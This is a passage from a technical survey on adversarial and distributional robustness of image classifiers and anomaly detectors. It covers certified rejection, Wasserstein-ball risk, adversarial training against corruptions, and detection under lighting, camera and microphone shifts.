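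*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that free rejection can hide a classifier's sensitivity to small changes. On MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4, a method called CCAT rejected only 1.82% of unchanged digits and had a robust accuracy of 75.5% by Tramèr's measure. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, some change no larger than 0.02 made CCAT reject them. As an anomaly detector, it would have a worst-case false alarm rate of at least 99.3% at a budget of 0.02.

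One response is to penalize rejections. *ATRO* (2020) uses a fixed penalty below one half, following work on rejection that goes back to Chow in 1957. With two labels, a higher penalty would make rejecting worse than guessing at random, which incurs a penalty of one half on average.

Chen and colleagues instead make the penalty for rejection depend on the size of the change. In their measure, a classifier fails if it mislabels any input changed by up to $\epsilon$ or rejects any input changed by up to $\alpha\epsilon$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is Tramèr's definition, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is ordinary adversarial risk.

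For two labels, they start from an ordinary classifier and reject everything within $\delta\epsilon$ of its boundary. An input is then safe if two things hold:

- It lies more than $(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon$ from the boundary, so that small changes do not reach the rejection strip.
- It lies more than $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ from the boundary, so that no allowed change crosses the whole strip.

The best choice makes these distances equal, with $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$. The original classifier must then be robust at

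$$\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\epsilon$$

This is $\epsilon/2$ if rejecting a perturbed input does not count as an error, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorems. If every rejection within the perturbation budget counts as an error, it is $\epsilon$ and rejection gives no advantage. The second case applies to anomaly detectors, because they should not flag a harmlessly changed normal input.

An anomaly detector can benefit from rejection if it has a third verdict, such as "send to an inspector". On the number line with a single anomaly at 1.3, the budget can be at most 0.15 with two verdicts. With three, the detector can send inputs between 1 and 1.3 to the inspector, and no change smaller than 0.3 can turn "normal" into "anomalous" or the reverse. However, at a budget of 0.29, an opponent can cause about 15% of normal inputs to be sent to the inspector.

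### Certified detection from Lipschitz margins

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues aim to reject adversarial inputs with a guarantee and without retraining the classifier. They assume that the opponent moves a correctly classified input by at most $\epsilon$ in Euclidean distance and succeeds if the predicted label changes. A certified detector must reject every input that has been altered in this way and changes the label. It may also reject unchanged inputs, so its false alarm rate matters as much as the guarantee.

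Let the margin $q(x)$ be the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest label scores, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores. Suppose an attack changes the label from $y$ at $x$ to $j$ at $x'$. The difference between the scores for $y$ and $j$ is at least $q(x)$ before the attack and at most $-q(x')$ after it. That difference can change by at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$, so

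$$q(x) + q(x') \le \sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$$

The defender does not know $x$, but $q(x)$ cannot be negative, so rejecting every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ catches every successful attack of size at most $\epsilon$.

Half that threshold is enough if the defender only needs to protect inputs that the detector accepts when unchanged. $x$ and $x'$ cannot both pass, because their margins would then add up to more than the limit.

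Protecting normal inputs from false alarms is harder. An opponent can lower a margin by up to $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$, so an input is certain to stay accepted only if its original margin is more than twice the full threshold.

The first two rows of the table use SortNet, a network with a known Lipschitz constant. The other rows use ordinary networks with an estimated constant. The last column gives the share of successful attacks for which the guarantee holds.

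| Data and network | Budget ($\ell_2$) | Attacks rejected | Unchanged inputs rejected | Attacks certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SortNet | 0.1 | 100% | 10.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, SortNet | 0.5 | 100% | 58.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 9.0% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 34.4% | 38.1% |

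Zhang and colleagues compare their SortNet results with a rule that rejects any input whose certified radius is below $\epsilon$. At a budget of 0.5, that rule rejected 86% of unchanged inputs. But a margin below $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ is the same condition as a Lipschitz radius below $\epsilon$, so the improvement over that rule presumably comes from calculating the radius differently and not from the new inequality.

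For ordinary networks, the program estimates $L$ separately for each test input $z$. It runs a short attack on $z$ that stays within distance $\epsilon$ and ends at some $z'$. Let $q(z')$ be the margin of $z$'s label at $z'$, which is negative if the label has changed. The estimate and the rejection rule are

$$L' = \frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}, \qquad q(z)+q(z') \le \sqrt{2}\,L'\epsilon$$

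Substituting the first into the second gives $q(z') \le 0$. The Lipschitz estimate cancels, so the detector rejects an input if its own attack can change the label. This is close to Tramèr's second construction, but it uses a quick search instead of an exhaustive one and a radius of $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon/2$.

This also explains the high detection rates. If $z$ is a successful adversarial input, the original lies within $\epsilon$ of it and has a different label, so a perfect search would always find a label change. However, the detector also rejects any unperturbed input whose label the search can change. Adversarial training makes such inputs rarer. On VGG16 at a budget of 0.5, it cut the false alarm rate from 93.6% to 32.2% for a second version of the detector, which also uses a nearby point where the margin peaks.

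### When the Lipschitz estimate is too low

The guarantee applies to an attack from $x$ to $x'$ only if the estimate $L'$ is at least

$$L^* = \frac{q(x)+q(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\|x'-x\|}$$

Suppose the opponent uses the full budget of 0.1, the original margin is 0.4 and the new margin is 1. Then $L^* = 9.9$. If the estimate is 9.9 or more, the detector provably rejects the attack. If the estimate is between 7.1 and 9.9, the detector still rejects it, but without a guarantee. If the estimate is below 7.1, the search fails to change the label and the attack gets through.

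In the VGG16 tests, the estimate was too low for 37.4% of successful attacks at a budget of 0.05 and for 23.4% at 0.1. The shortfall was usually small, and the detector rejected all of these attacks anyway. But $L^*$ depends on the original input, which the defender never sees, so a user cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a particular input. Researchers can still calculate the certified share in an experiment.

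The certified share also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues used an attack that maximizes the margin of the wrong label, the certified share on VGG16 at a budget of 0.1 fell from 76.4% to 9.0%, although the detector still rejected every attack. On ImageNet at a budget of 0.5, the same kind of attack changed the label of 46.6% of images. The detector caught 94.0% of those, so 2.8% of all images were both mislabelled and accepted.

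Taking the largest estimate from several searches raised the certified share under this attack to 98.0% on VGG16 and 92.5% on ImageNet. In the tests with ordinary attacks, it increased the false alarm rate by up to 5.8 percentage points. Even the largest estimate can be too low, so only a valid bound on $L$ gives a guarantee against every attack within the budget.

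## Robustness to a changed data distribution, and its link to small input changes

Adversarial risk measures a model's error when an opponent changes each input separately. But all the inputs often change together, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or a sensor drifts. A model is distributionally robust if its error is low on every data distribution in a stated set around the original one. For one choice of set, the model's highest error over the set equals its adversarial risk.

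### The worst distribution in a set

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss under one distribution $P$, which the training data represent. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for the model with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in a set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta, Z)\big]$$

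Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $Z$ for an input with its label. For a fixed model, the inner maximum measures how badly the model can do if the distribution changes within $\mathcal{U}$.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of distributions with a given mean and variance stays large however much data the designer collects. Many later methods instead use a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance $r$ of $P$, and the designer can shrink $r$ as data accumulate. Which distributions the ball contains also depends on how distance is measured.

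### Reweighting the data

A divergence compares the densities $q$ and $p$ of two distributions at each point:

$$D_\phi(Q, P) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\left[\phi\left(\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}\right)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1) = 0$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $\phi(s) = s\log s - s + 1$. It is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to a region where $P$ gives none, so every distribution in a KL ball is a reweighted version of $P$. If $P$ is a finite training set, the opponent can only change how much each example counts.

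On the number line, the detector flags the 5% of normal inputs with $|x| > 0.95$. An opponent with a KL budget of $r$ can raise this false alarm rate to the value $v$ at which

$$v \log\frac{v}{0.05} + (1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{0.95} = r$$

A budget of 0.1 gives 17.3%. A budget of $\log 20$, or about 3, is enough to put all the weight on the flagged inputs and reach 100%.

If the designer raises the threshold to 1, no distribution shift within a KL ball of any size can cause a false alarm, because no normal input lies beyond 1. But a sensor that reads 0.5 too high would set off an alarm for a quarter of normal inputs, and no KL ball includes this shift.

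Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Unlike most divergences, it allows probability to move to inputs that never occur under $P$. An opponent allowed a distance of $r$ can therefore move a share $r$ of the probability to the worst possible input. With $r = 0.1$, this raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 15%, or from 0% to 10% if the threshold is 1. Statisticians use the same distance to model contaminated data.

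### Moving the data

Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A plan for the move, which mathematicians call a coupling, is a random pair $(X, X')$ in which $X$ has distribution $P$ and $X'$ has distribution $Q$. The $p$-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \min_{\text{plans}} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[d(X,X')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

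For $p = 1$ the cost is the average distance moved. For $p = \infty$ it is the longest distance moved, ignoring moves with probability zero. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) explains informally that, in the second case, $Q$ is within $\epsilon$ of $P$ if one can produce $Q$ by moving each point by at most $\epsilon$.

That is also what the opponent does in the definition of adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog make the link exact. For any non-negative loss $g$ that meets a technical condition described below,

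$$\max_{W_\infty(P,Q) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim Q}\big[g(X')\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(X)} g(x')\Big]$$

The opponent picks a whole distribution on the left side and the worst change to each input on the right. If no maximum exists, "max" means the least upper bound.

The proof has two halves:

1. The left side cannot exceed the right. If $Q$ is in the ball, some plan moves every $X$ to an $X'$ at most $\epsilon$ away. Then $g(X')$ is no larger than the worst loss in the ball around $X$. Taking the average over $X$ gives the inequality.
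2. The left side can reach the right. Move each $x$ to the worst point $m(x)$ within $\epsilon$ of it. The distribution of $m(X)$ is in the Wasserstein ball, and its average loss is the right-hand side.

If a ball has no worst point, the opponent can choose points whose loss is as close to the upper bound as they like.

### The conditions on labels and measurability

Applying this result separately to the inputs of each label gives adversarial risk. The opponent may move each label's inputs by up to $\epsilon$, but may not change any label or how common each label is. *Adversarial flows* (2024) enforces this rule by making the distance infinite if any probability moves from one label to another. Without such a rule, an opponent could raise the error rate just by relabelling the data.

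In the shifted distribution, a changed input keeps its original label even if the change alters its true label. For example, if a change adds a real scratch to a photograph of a normal product, the photograph is still labelled "normal". The equivalence therefore concerns corrupted-instance risk.

The technical condition is measurability, which means the averages in the theorem must be well defined. This can fail in unusual cases, because probability theory normally assigns probabilities to a class of sets called Borel sets, and Pydi and Jog show that the points within $\epsilon$ of a Borel set need not form another Borel set. They solve this by assigning probabilities to a larger class of sets. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) raises the same difficulty and offers only an informal argument for the equivalence. The problem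 does not arise for a neural network with a continuous loss, because the worst loss in a ball then varies continuously with the ball's centre.

### Maps, random moves and distributions

Other papers define the opponent more narrowly. In one version, the opponent uses a transport map, which sends each input with a given label to a single destination. In another, they use a Markov kernel, which chooses at random among several destinations. Both must stay within $\epsilon$ of the original input. A map is a kernel with no randomness, and every kernel produces a distribution in the $\infty$-Wasserstein ball, so

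$$R_{\text{map}} \le R_{\text{kernel}} \le R_{W_\infty}$$

Pydi and Jog prove that all three equal adversarial risk if the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby. In Euclidean space, this condition guarantees that each ball contains a point where the loss is highest. They also prove that maps are as powerful as distributions when the loss counts errors and the region for each label is a Borel set.

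The opponent gains nothing from randomness here, because moving an input to the single worst point does at least as much harm as spreading it randomly over several points. For example, if every normal input were 0, a map could only move them all to the same point. The Wasserstein ball would also contain distributions spread over $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$, but none of them would have a higher average loss than the worst point in that interval.

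*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) treats ordinary adversarial training as a special case of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and credits this connection to Staib and Jegelka (2017).

### What the equivalence adds

The distributional view leads to a second theorem. The lowest adversarial risk that any two-label classifier can reach equals the highest error rate that an opponent can force even when the classifier is chosen with knowledge of the shifted distributions. This value is therefore the same whether the classifier or the shifted distributions are chosen first.

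In the earlier example with a single anomaly at 1.3 and a budget of 0.2, the lowest possible risk was 2.5%. An opponent can force that risk by moving both the anomaly and the 5% of normal inputs between 0.9 and 1 to 1.1. Even a classifier built with knowledge of this attack cannot tell them apart, so at best it mislabels those normal inputs.

Pydi and Jog's Euclidean version of this theorem assumes that both distributions have densities, so it does not cover an anomaly distribution concentrated at a single point. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) removes that assumption.

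Frank and Niles-Weed use the theorem to study a weakness in adversarial training. Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so training minimises a smoother loss. For ordinary training with two labels, a standard convex loss is a safe substitute because driving the average loss to its minimum also minimises the error rate. They prove exactly which losses have this property under attack for every data distribution, and none of them is convex.

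For some distributions, a convex loss still works. Frank gives the example of two classes with Gaussian distributions of equal variance. The convex loss is safe if the budget is less than half the distance between the two means, but can fail if the budget is larger.

### Why other Wasserstein balls give different answers

A sensor offset of 0.5 moves every normal input on the number line by 0.5, so the shifted distribution is at distance 0.5 from the original for every $p$. The table compares the false alarm rate under this offset with the worst cases at the same budget, with the threshold kept at 0.95.

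| Change to normal inputs | False alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Sensor offset of 0.5 | 27.5% |
| Worst case, $W_\infty \le 0.5$ | 55% |
| Worst case, $W_{10} \le 0.5$ | 71% |
| Worst case, $W_2 \le 0.5$ | 96% |
| Worst case, $W_1 \le 0.5$ | 100% |

The offset spreads normal inputs evenly over $[-0.5, 1.5]$, and 27.5% of that interval lies above 0.95. The $\infty$-Wasserstein worst case is twice as high because the opponent can push positive inputs up and negative inputs down, while a faulty sensor pushes all inputs in the same direction.

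A 1-Wasserstein budget limits only the average distance moved. An input at 0.9 needs to move just over 0.05 to cross the threshold, which leaves more of the budget for an input at 0, which must move 0.95. Pushing every normal input just past the threshold requires an average move of

$$\int_0^{0.95} (0.95 - u)\,du = \frac{0.95^2}{2} = 0.451$$

where $u = |x|$ is uniform on $[0,1]$. This is within the budget of 0.5, so every normal input can trigger an alarm. A 1-Wasserstein budget of only 0.125 already gives 55%.

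The difference also affects the choice of threshold. The threshold of 1.45 limits the $\infty$-Wasserstein worst case to 5% but leaves the 1-Wasserstein worst case at about 65%. No finite threshold brings the 1-Wasserstein worst case to zero, because the opponent can always move a small share of the inputs a long way. The 1-Wasserstein model is far too pessimistic if the designer expects every reading to drift slightly, but it may be reasonable if a few sensors fail badly.

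An opponent whose budget limits the average distance that inputs move can do more damage by moving them at random. Suppose the data set has a single normal input, at 0, the detector raises an alarm past 0.95, and the 1-Wasserstein budget is 0.5. A transport map sends each input to one fixed destination, so it can move this input by at most 0.5 and causes no false alarms. A Markov kernel can choose the destination at random, so it can move the input just past 0.95 about 52.6% of the time and leave it in place otherwise, since $0.526 \times 0.95 \approx 0.5$. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses this freedom by collecting several possible destinations for each data point, then dividing the point's probability among them to do the most damage within the budget.

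If the original distribution has a density, each single point has probability zero, so there is no probability at a point to split. In this case, *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) uses a theorem by Brenier to replace the search over distributions with a search over transport maps.

Many real changes combine small movements with a few gross errors. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius $r$ allows both. A share $r$ of the data may move anywhere, and the rest may move by up to $r$. Kuhn and colleagues give a formula for the worst case. With $r = 0.1$, small moves raise the false alarm rate on the number line from 5% to 15%, and large moves raise it further to 25%. Because $r$ limits both a share and a distance, switching from metres to millimetres changes what the ball allows.

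### From worst cases to measured shifts

A classifier's adversarial risk at budget $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on its error under every distribution within $\infty$-Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Natural shifts are usually too large for this guarantee to cover. Brightening a photograph by 10% of the full scale changes each colour value by about 25/255, roughly three times the usual budget of 8/255. Photographs from a new source are different images rather than altered copies of the old ones, so they may not be within any small distance of them.

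Researchers therefore measure accuracy on the changed data. This test uses the same shifted data for every model, whereas the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball depends on the model under attack. Experiments in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) suggest that the two kinds of test can overlap. A network was trained to alter CIFAR-10 images in ways that harmed one image classifier. The same changes lowered the accuracy of four other classifiers of the same design by 39 to 56 percentage points, but were less effective against classifiers of different designs.

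### Adversarial training and image corruptions

Adversarial training can help a classifier cope with blur, noise and similar corruptions. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on five sets of small medical images. The adversarial training used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They then tested the networks on images with noise, blur, altered contrast, heavy compression and other changes not used in training. The table shows balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, for tissue slides (PathMNIST) and retinal scans (OctMNIST).

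| Data | Training | Unchanged images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in four of the five sets, all except PneumoniaMNIST, but lowered accuracy on unchanged images in all five. The better choice therefore depends on how common corruption is. On these figures, the adversarially trained network does better overall if more than about 37% of tissue slides, or more than about 24% of retinal scans, are corrupted.

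A second experiment suggests why. Mouton and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then gave the image that class as its label. To a person, the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong. A network trained on this set still classified 59.24% of the original PathMNIST test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. It must have learned from faint patterns that a small attack can alter. These patterns predict the label well in clean images, but the network did only slightly better than chance on most of the corrupted sets. Ordinary networks also use these patterns, while adversarial training discourages their use.

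The ordinary networks were at a disadvantage in this comparison because Mouton and colleagues did not train them on corrupted images. They note that doing so might shrink the gap. They also used only artificial corruptions, so the results do not show how the networks would perform on images from another hospital.

Work on larger photographs somewhat supports this explanation. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with adversarially trained versions of the same design. On unchanged images, the ordinary network scored 76.15% and the adversarially trained ones between 62.8% and 73.2%. Of the images that the ordinary network classified correctly and one of the adversarially trained networks did not, the ordinary network got only 23.7% right after heavy filtering removed the fine detail.

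The same filtering method, at a milder setting, raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on images that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly. Part of both effects comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the images. Changing the images can only lower a network's accuracy if it was right about all of them, and can only raise it if it was wrong about all of them.

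### New data sources and new backgrounds

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that methods effective against synthetic changes, such as corruptions, brought little or no consistent improvement on real shifted data. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture. Adversarial training improved adversarial robustness, while pre-training on more data or without labels improved natural robustness.

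Some shifts change how often combinations of features occur. In the Waterbirds data set, most training photographs show water birds against water and land birds against land. A classifier can then do well by using the background, but it fails when the test set contains equal numbers of each combination. This shift only reweights existing groups. If 95% of training images have the matching background, the KL divergence of the balanced test set from the training set is about 0.83, counting only the groups. A small $\infty$-Wasserstein ball does not cover the shift, because turning a forest into a lake changes many pixels by large amounts.

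Adversarial training can make a model rely more on the background. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies this with a linear classifier and two features, one that always matches the label and one that usually does, as the background might. The result depends partly on which feature separates the classes more easily.

Suppose an $\ell_\infty$ attack weakens each feature's signal by 0.5. If the bird's shape has a signal of 1 and the background a signal of 2, they fall to 0.5 and 1.5. The background was twice as strong as the shape and is now three times as strong, so a model trained on attacked data relies more on the background. If the two strengths were swapped, it would rely more on the shape.

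Wang, Pan and Wang find this pattern when the background matches the label very often. When it matches less often, training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks reduces reliance on the background over a wide range of feature strengths, while training with $\ell_2$ attacks shows no comparable benefit. Their experiments use synthetic data that fits the theory, and they note that feature strength is hard to measure in real images.

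Increasing model and data set size has improved robustness more consistently. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on corruptions, artistic renderings, geometric masks and other visible changes. They measured the failure rate, which is the share of images that a model classified correctly before the change but incorrectly after it. This rate fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 for each tenfold increase in model size. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so these trends do not separate the two effects. DINOv2, trained on carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, even though some of the other models were trained on about 155 times as much data.

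Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three networks on images covered with semi-transparent geometric patterns. The networks became better at handling patterns with new shapes, but not patterns in new colours.

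## Changed conditions in anomaly detection

A classifier should keep giving the same labels when it receives photographs from a new camera. This is harder for an anomaly detector, because its purpose is to detect inputs that differ from the training data, and these photographs do differ. A robust detector must ignore some differences and flag others. A nuisance shift is a change in conditions that it should ignore, such as a dimmer lamp or a different microphone position.

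*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes the task as telling apart two shifts in the distribution of normal data, one that produces anomalies and one that produces normal data recorded under new conditions.

### What normal data leave open

A rotated part can be normal in one factory and a defect in another. If both factories run the same training program on identical photographs of upright parts, they get the same detector. That detector will misclassify a rotated part in one of the factories, even if both train on more photographs of upright parts.

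Defining anomalies by low density does not fully determine which inputs are anomalous either. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) points out that infinitely many regions contain 95% of the normal data. Choosing the region with the highest density is not neutral, because the choice depends on how the inputs are represented.

For example, suppose normal inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so values near 0 are the rarest. If we record $z = x^4$ instead of $x$, we lose no information, because we can recover $x$ by taking the fourth root. But the density of $z$ is $1/(2\sqrt{z})$, which is highest near 0, so the inputs that looked most anomalous now look most normal. Le Lan and Dinh show how to construct a representation that gives each point almost any chosen density, and conclude that designers must state their prior knowledge explicitly.

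Using the reference distribution of Steinwart and colleagues is one way to do so. Re-expressing the data multiplies the normal density and the reference density by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, but the designer still has to choose the reference.

Another way is to specify which attributes the detector should ignore. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, imagine a detector of traffic violations whose training videos show only women driving taxis and only men driving buses. This detector is likely to flag a woman driving a bus lawfully. They argue that an operator can often list irrelevant attributes in advance, even though nobody can list every future anomaly.

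Red PANDA requires a label for the nuisance attribute on each training image. It trains a network to produce features whose distribution is the same for every value of that attribute. In a test on SmallNORB, a set of images of objects seen from many directions, camera direction was the nuisance attribute, and the training data omitted some combinations of object and direction. With a strong earlier detector, a normal image with an unfamiliar combination received a higher anomaly score than one with a familiar combination 87.0% of the time. Red PANDA reduced this to 58.1%, where 50% would be ideal, and raised detection AUROC from 94.8% to 95.3%.

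The method works only if the nuisance attribute already varies in the training data. If a factory takes all its photographs with one camera under one lamp, for example, there is no variation in camera or lighting to label.

### Robustness to a named family of shifts

Let $C$ be a list of conditions, with condition 0 the original one. Under condition $c$, let $X_c^+$ be a random normal input and $X_c^-$ a random anomaly. A detector with score $s$ and threshold $t$ is robust over $C$ with tolerance $\delta$ if, for every $c$ in $C$,

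$$\Pr[s(X_c^+) > t] \le \Pr[s(X_0^+) > t] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[s(X_c^-) \le t] \le \Pr[s(X_0^-) \le t] + \delta$$

The first line limits the increase in false alarms, and the second limits the increase in missed anomalies. A version for rankings requires AUROC to drop by at most $\delta$ from its original value under each condition. All of these requirements cover only the listed conditions, unlike a guarantee over a Wasserstein ball.

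The list must contain only changes that leave normal inputs normal. In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (October 2026), Efe and Temizel darken test photographs but do not brighten them, because brightening can turn pale parts uniformly white and erase them. They also zoom out but not in, because zooming in can crop a part and create a real anomaly.

If a detector encounters several conditions during one shift, it must also rank inputs correctly across them. In *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023) require every normal input to score below every anomaly, even if one comes from the original conditions and the other from the new ones. A detector can have a perfect AUROC under each condition and still fail this requirement.

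### How a threshold fails while the ranking holds

On the number line, adding 1 to every test score left AUROC at 1 but made the detector flag every normal input. A mixture of conditions can also spoil the ranking. Suppose a dimmer lamp adds 2.5 to every score. Normal inputs then score between 2.5 and 3.5 instead of between 0 and 1, and anomalies score 5.5 instead of 3.

If half of the inputs come from each lamp, AUROC over the whole set falls to 87.5%. A quarter of all pairs compare an anomaly under the bright lamp, which scores 3, with a normal input under the dim one, and the anomaly scores higher in only half of these. No single threshold works well. A threshold must be below 3 to catch every anomaly, but it then flags more than half of the normal inputs under the dim lamp. Separate thresholds of 0.95 for the bright lamp and 3.45 for the dim one would bring false alarms back to 5% under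 each, with no missed anomalies.

*Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If a share $\lambda$ of the normal inputs comes from the original conditions $S$ and the rest from the new conditions $T$, the variance of their scores is

$$\lambda\,\text{Var}_S(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\text{Var}_T(s) + \lambda(1-\lambda)\big(\mathbb{E}_S[s] - \mathbb{E}_T[s]\big)^2$$

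In the lamp example, the first two terms add up to 0.083 and the last is 1.56, so about 95% of the variation in normal scores comes from the lamp.

Offsets of this kind are a central problem in the DCASE challenge, a yearly competition whose second task is to detect faulty machines by sound. In the 2026 task, described in *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026), participants get 990 normal recordings of each machine under its original conditions and only 10 under new ones. The new conditions may differ in the machine's speed or load, the microphone's position, or the background noise. Participants do not know which conditions a test recording comes from, and must use one threshold for both.

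The organisers compute one AUROC for each set of conditions, comparing the normal recordings from that set with the anomalous recordings from both sets. For one machine type, their autoencoder baseline had an AUROC of 75.6% under the original conditions and 37.9% under the new ones, where normal recordings usually received higher anomaly scores than anomalous recordings. A second baseline measures the reconstruction error against separate statistics for each set of conditions and keeps the smaller result. Its AUROC was 77.3% under the original conditions and 53.2% under the new ones.

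Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, explain where the offset comes from in detectors that measure the distance to the nearest normal recording. Training packs recordings from the original conditions into tight clusters, but the network may spread out recordings from the new conditions. With so few examples of the new conditions, even a normal recording may be far from its nearest neighbour. Their remedy divides each distance by the local spacing of the normal data:

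$$s(x) = \min_{y} \frac{d(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(y,y_k)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the stored normal recordings and $y_k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $y$ among them. With $K = 1$, a distance of 0.2 from a recording whose nearest neighbour is 0.1 away counts the same as a distance of 0.6 from one whose nearest neighbour is 0.3 away. The method needs no condition labels, but it assumes that the spacing of normal recordings indicates how much variation is harmless.

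*Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (Mkrtchian, 2026) instead converts each score to its rank among normal scores from the conditions it most likely belongs to. This roughly halved the difference in false alarm rates between the two sets of conditions. On average, AUROC went from 13.8 points higher under the original conditions to 1.2 points lower after full calibration. But the typical gap for a single machine, ignoring direction, fell only from 15.1 to 14.0 points, so most of the apparent balance came from gaps in opposite directions cancelling out.

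Ten recordings are also too few to set a strict threshold. A new normal recording from the same conditions has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring above all ten, so the lowest false alarm rate they can support directly is about 9%. A lower rate, such as 5%, requires extrapolation.

### Capture shifts on a production line

Efe and Temizel tested whether detectors of logical anomalies, such as missing or wrongly combined parts, still work when the lighting or camera position changes. They randomly assigned each test photograph in MVTec LOCO, the standard benchmark for such anomalies, to one of seven conditions: unchanged; 20%, 40% or 60% darker; or zoomed out by 5%, 10% or 15%. They repeated the random assignment 100 times and averaged the results.

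The table shows AUROC on the unchanged photographs, the average AUROC over the six altered conditions tested separately, and the AUROC when all seven conditions are mixed.

| Detector | Unchanged | Conditions tested separately | Conditions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| Classifier trained on edited images | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
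| PatchCore | 75.4% | 68.3% | 65.7% |

Clean scores did not predict the ranking under shift. SALAD fell from second place to last, while LogSAD rose from fourth to second.

CSAD and SALAD failed for different reasons. CSAD lost 22.7 of its 29.6 points even when all the photographs shared one condition, so it had become worse at telling defective products from good ones. SALAD lost 23.3 of its 34.1 points only when the conditions were mixed, as in the lamp example on the number line. A factory could recover much of SALAD's loss by measuring the light and camera position and setting a threshold for each condition. With CSAD, the factory would have to keep conditions close to those in training.

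The classifier in the third row is Efe and Temizel's own method. A person writes a short description of a correct product, and a language model lists changes that would violate it. An image editor applies these changes to normal photographs, and a network learns to distinguish the edited photographs from the originals. The version in the table was not trained on darkened or zoomed-out images.

Efe and Temizel suggest that it is robust because the normal and edited photographs share the same lighting, so the network has to rely on other differences. They did not test this explanation separately. Their altered photographs are simpler than real changes, since a dim lamp adds sensor noise and uneven shadows. On unchanged photographs, CSAD was 4.5 points better, so it may be the better choice where conditions are tightly controlled.

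### Learning from augmented views

An earlier approach uses altered copies of normal images to train the detector to ignore certain changes. Cao, Zhu and Pang's GNL (generalized normality learning) builds on RD4AD, a detector with two networks. A fixed "teacher" network extracts features from an image, and a "student" network, trained only on normal images, rebuilds those features from a compressed version. The student should rebuild the features of anomalies poorly, so the mismatch between the two sets of features is used as the anomaly score.

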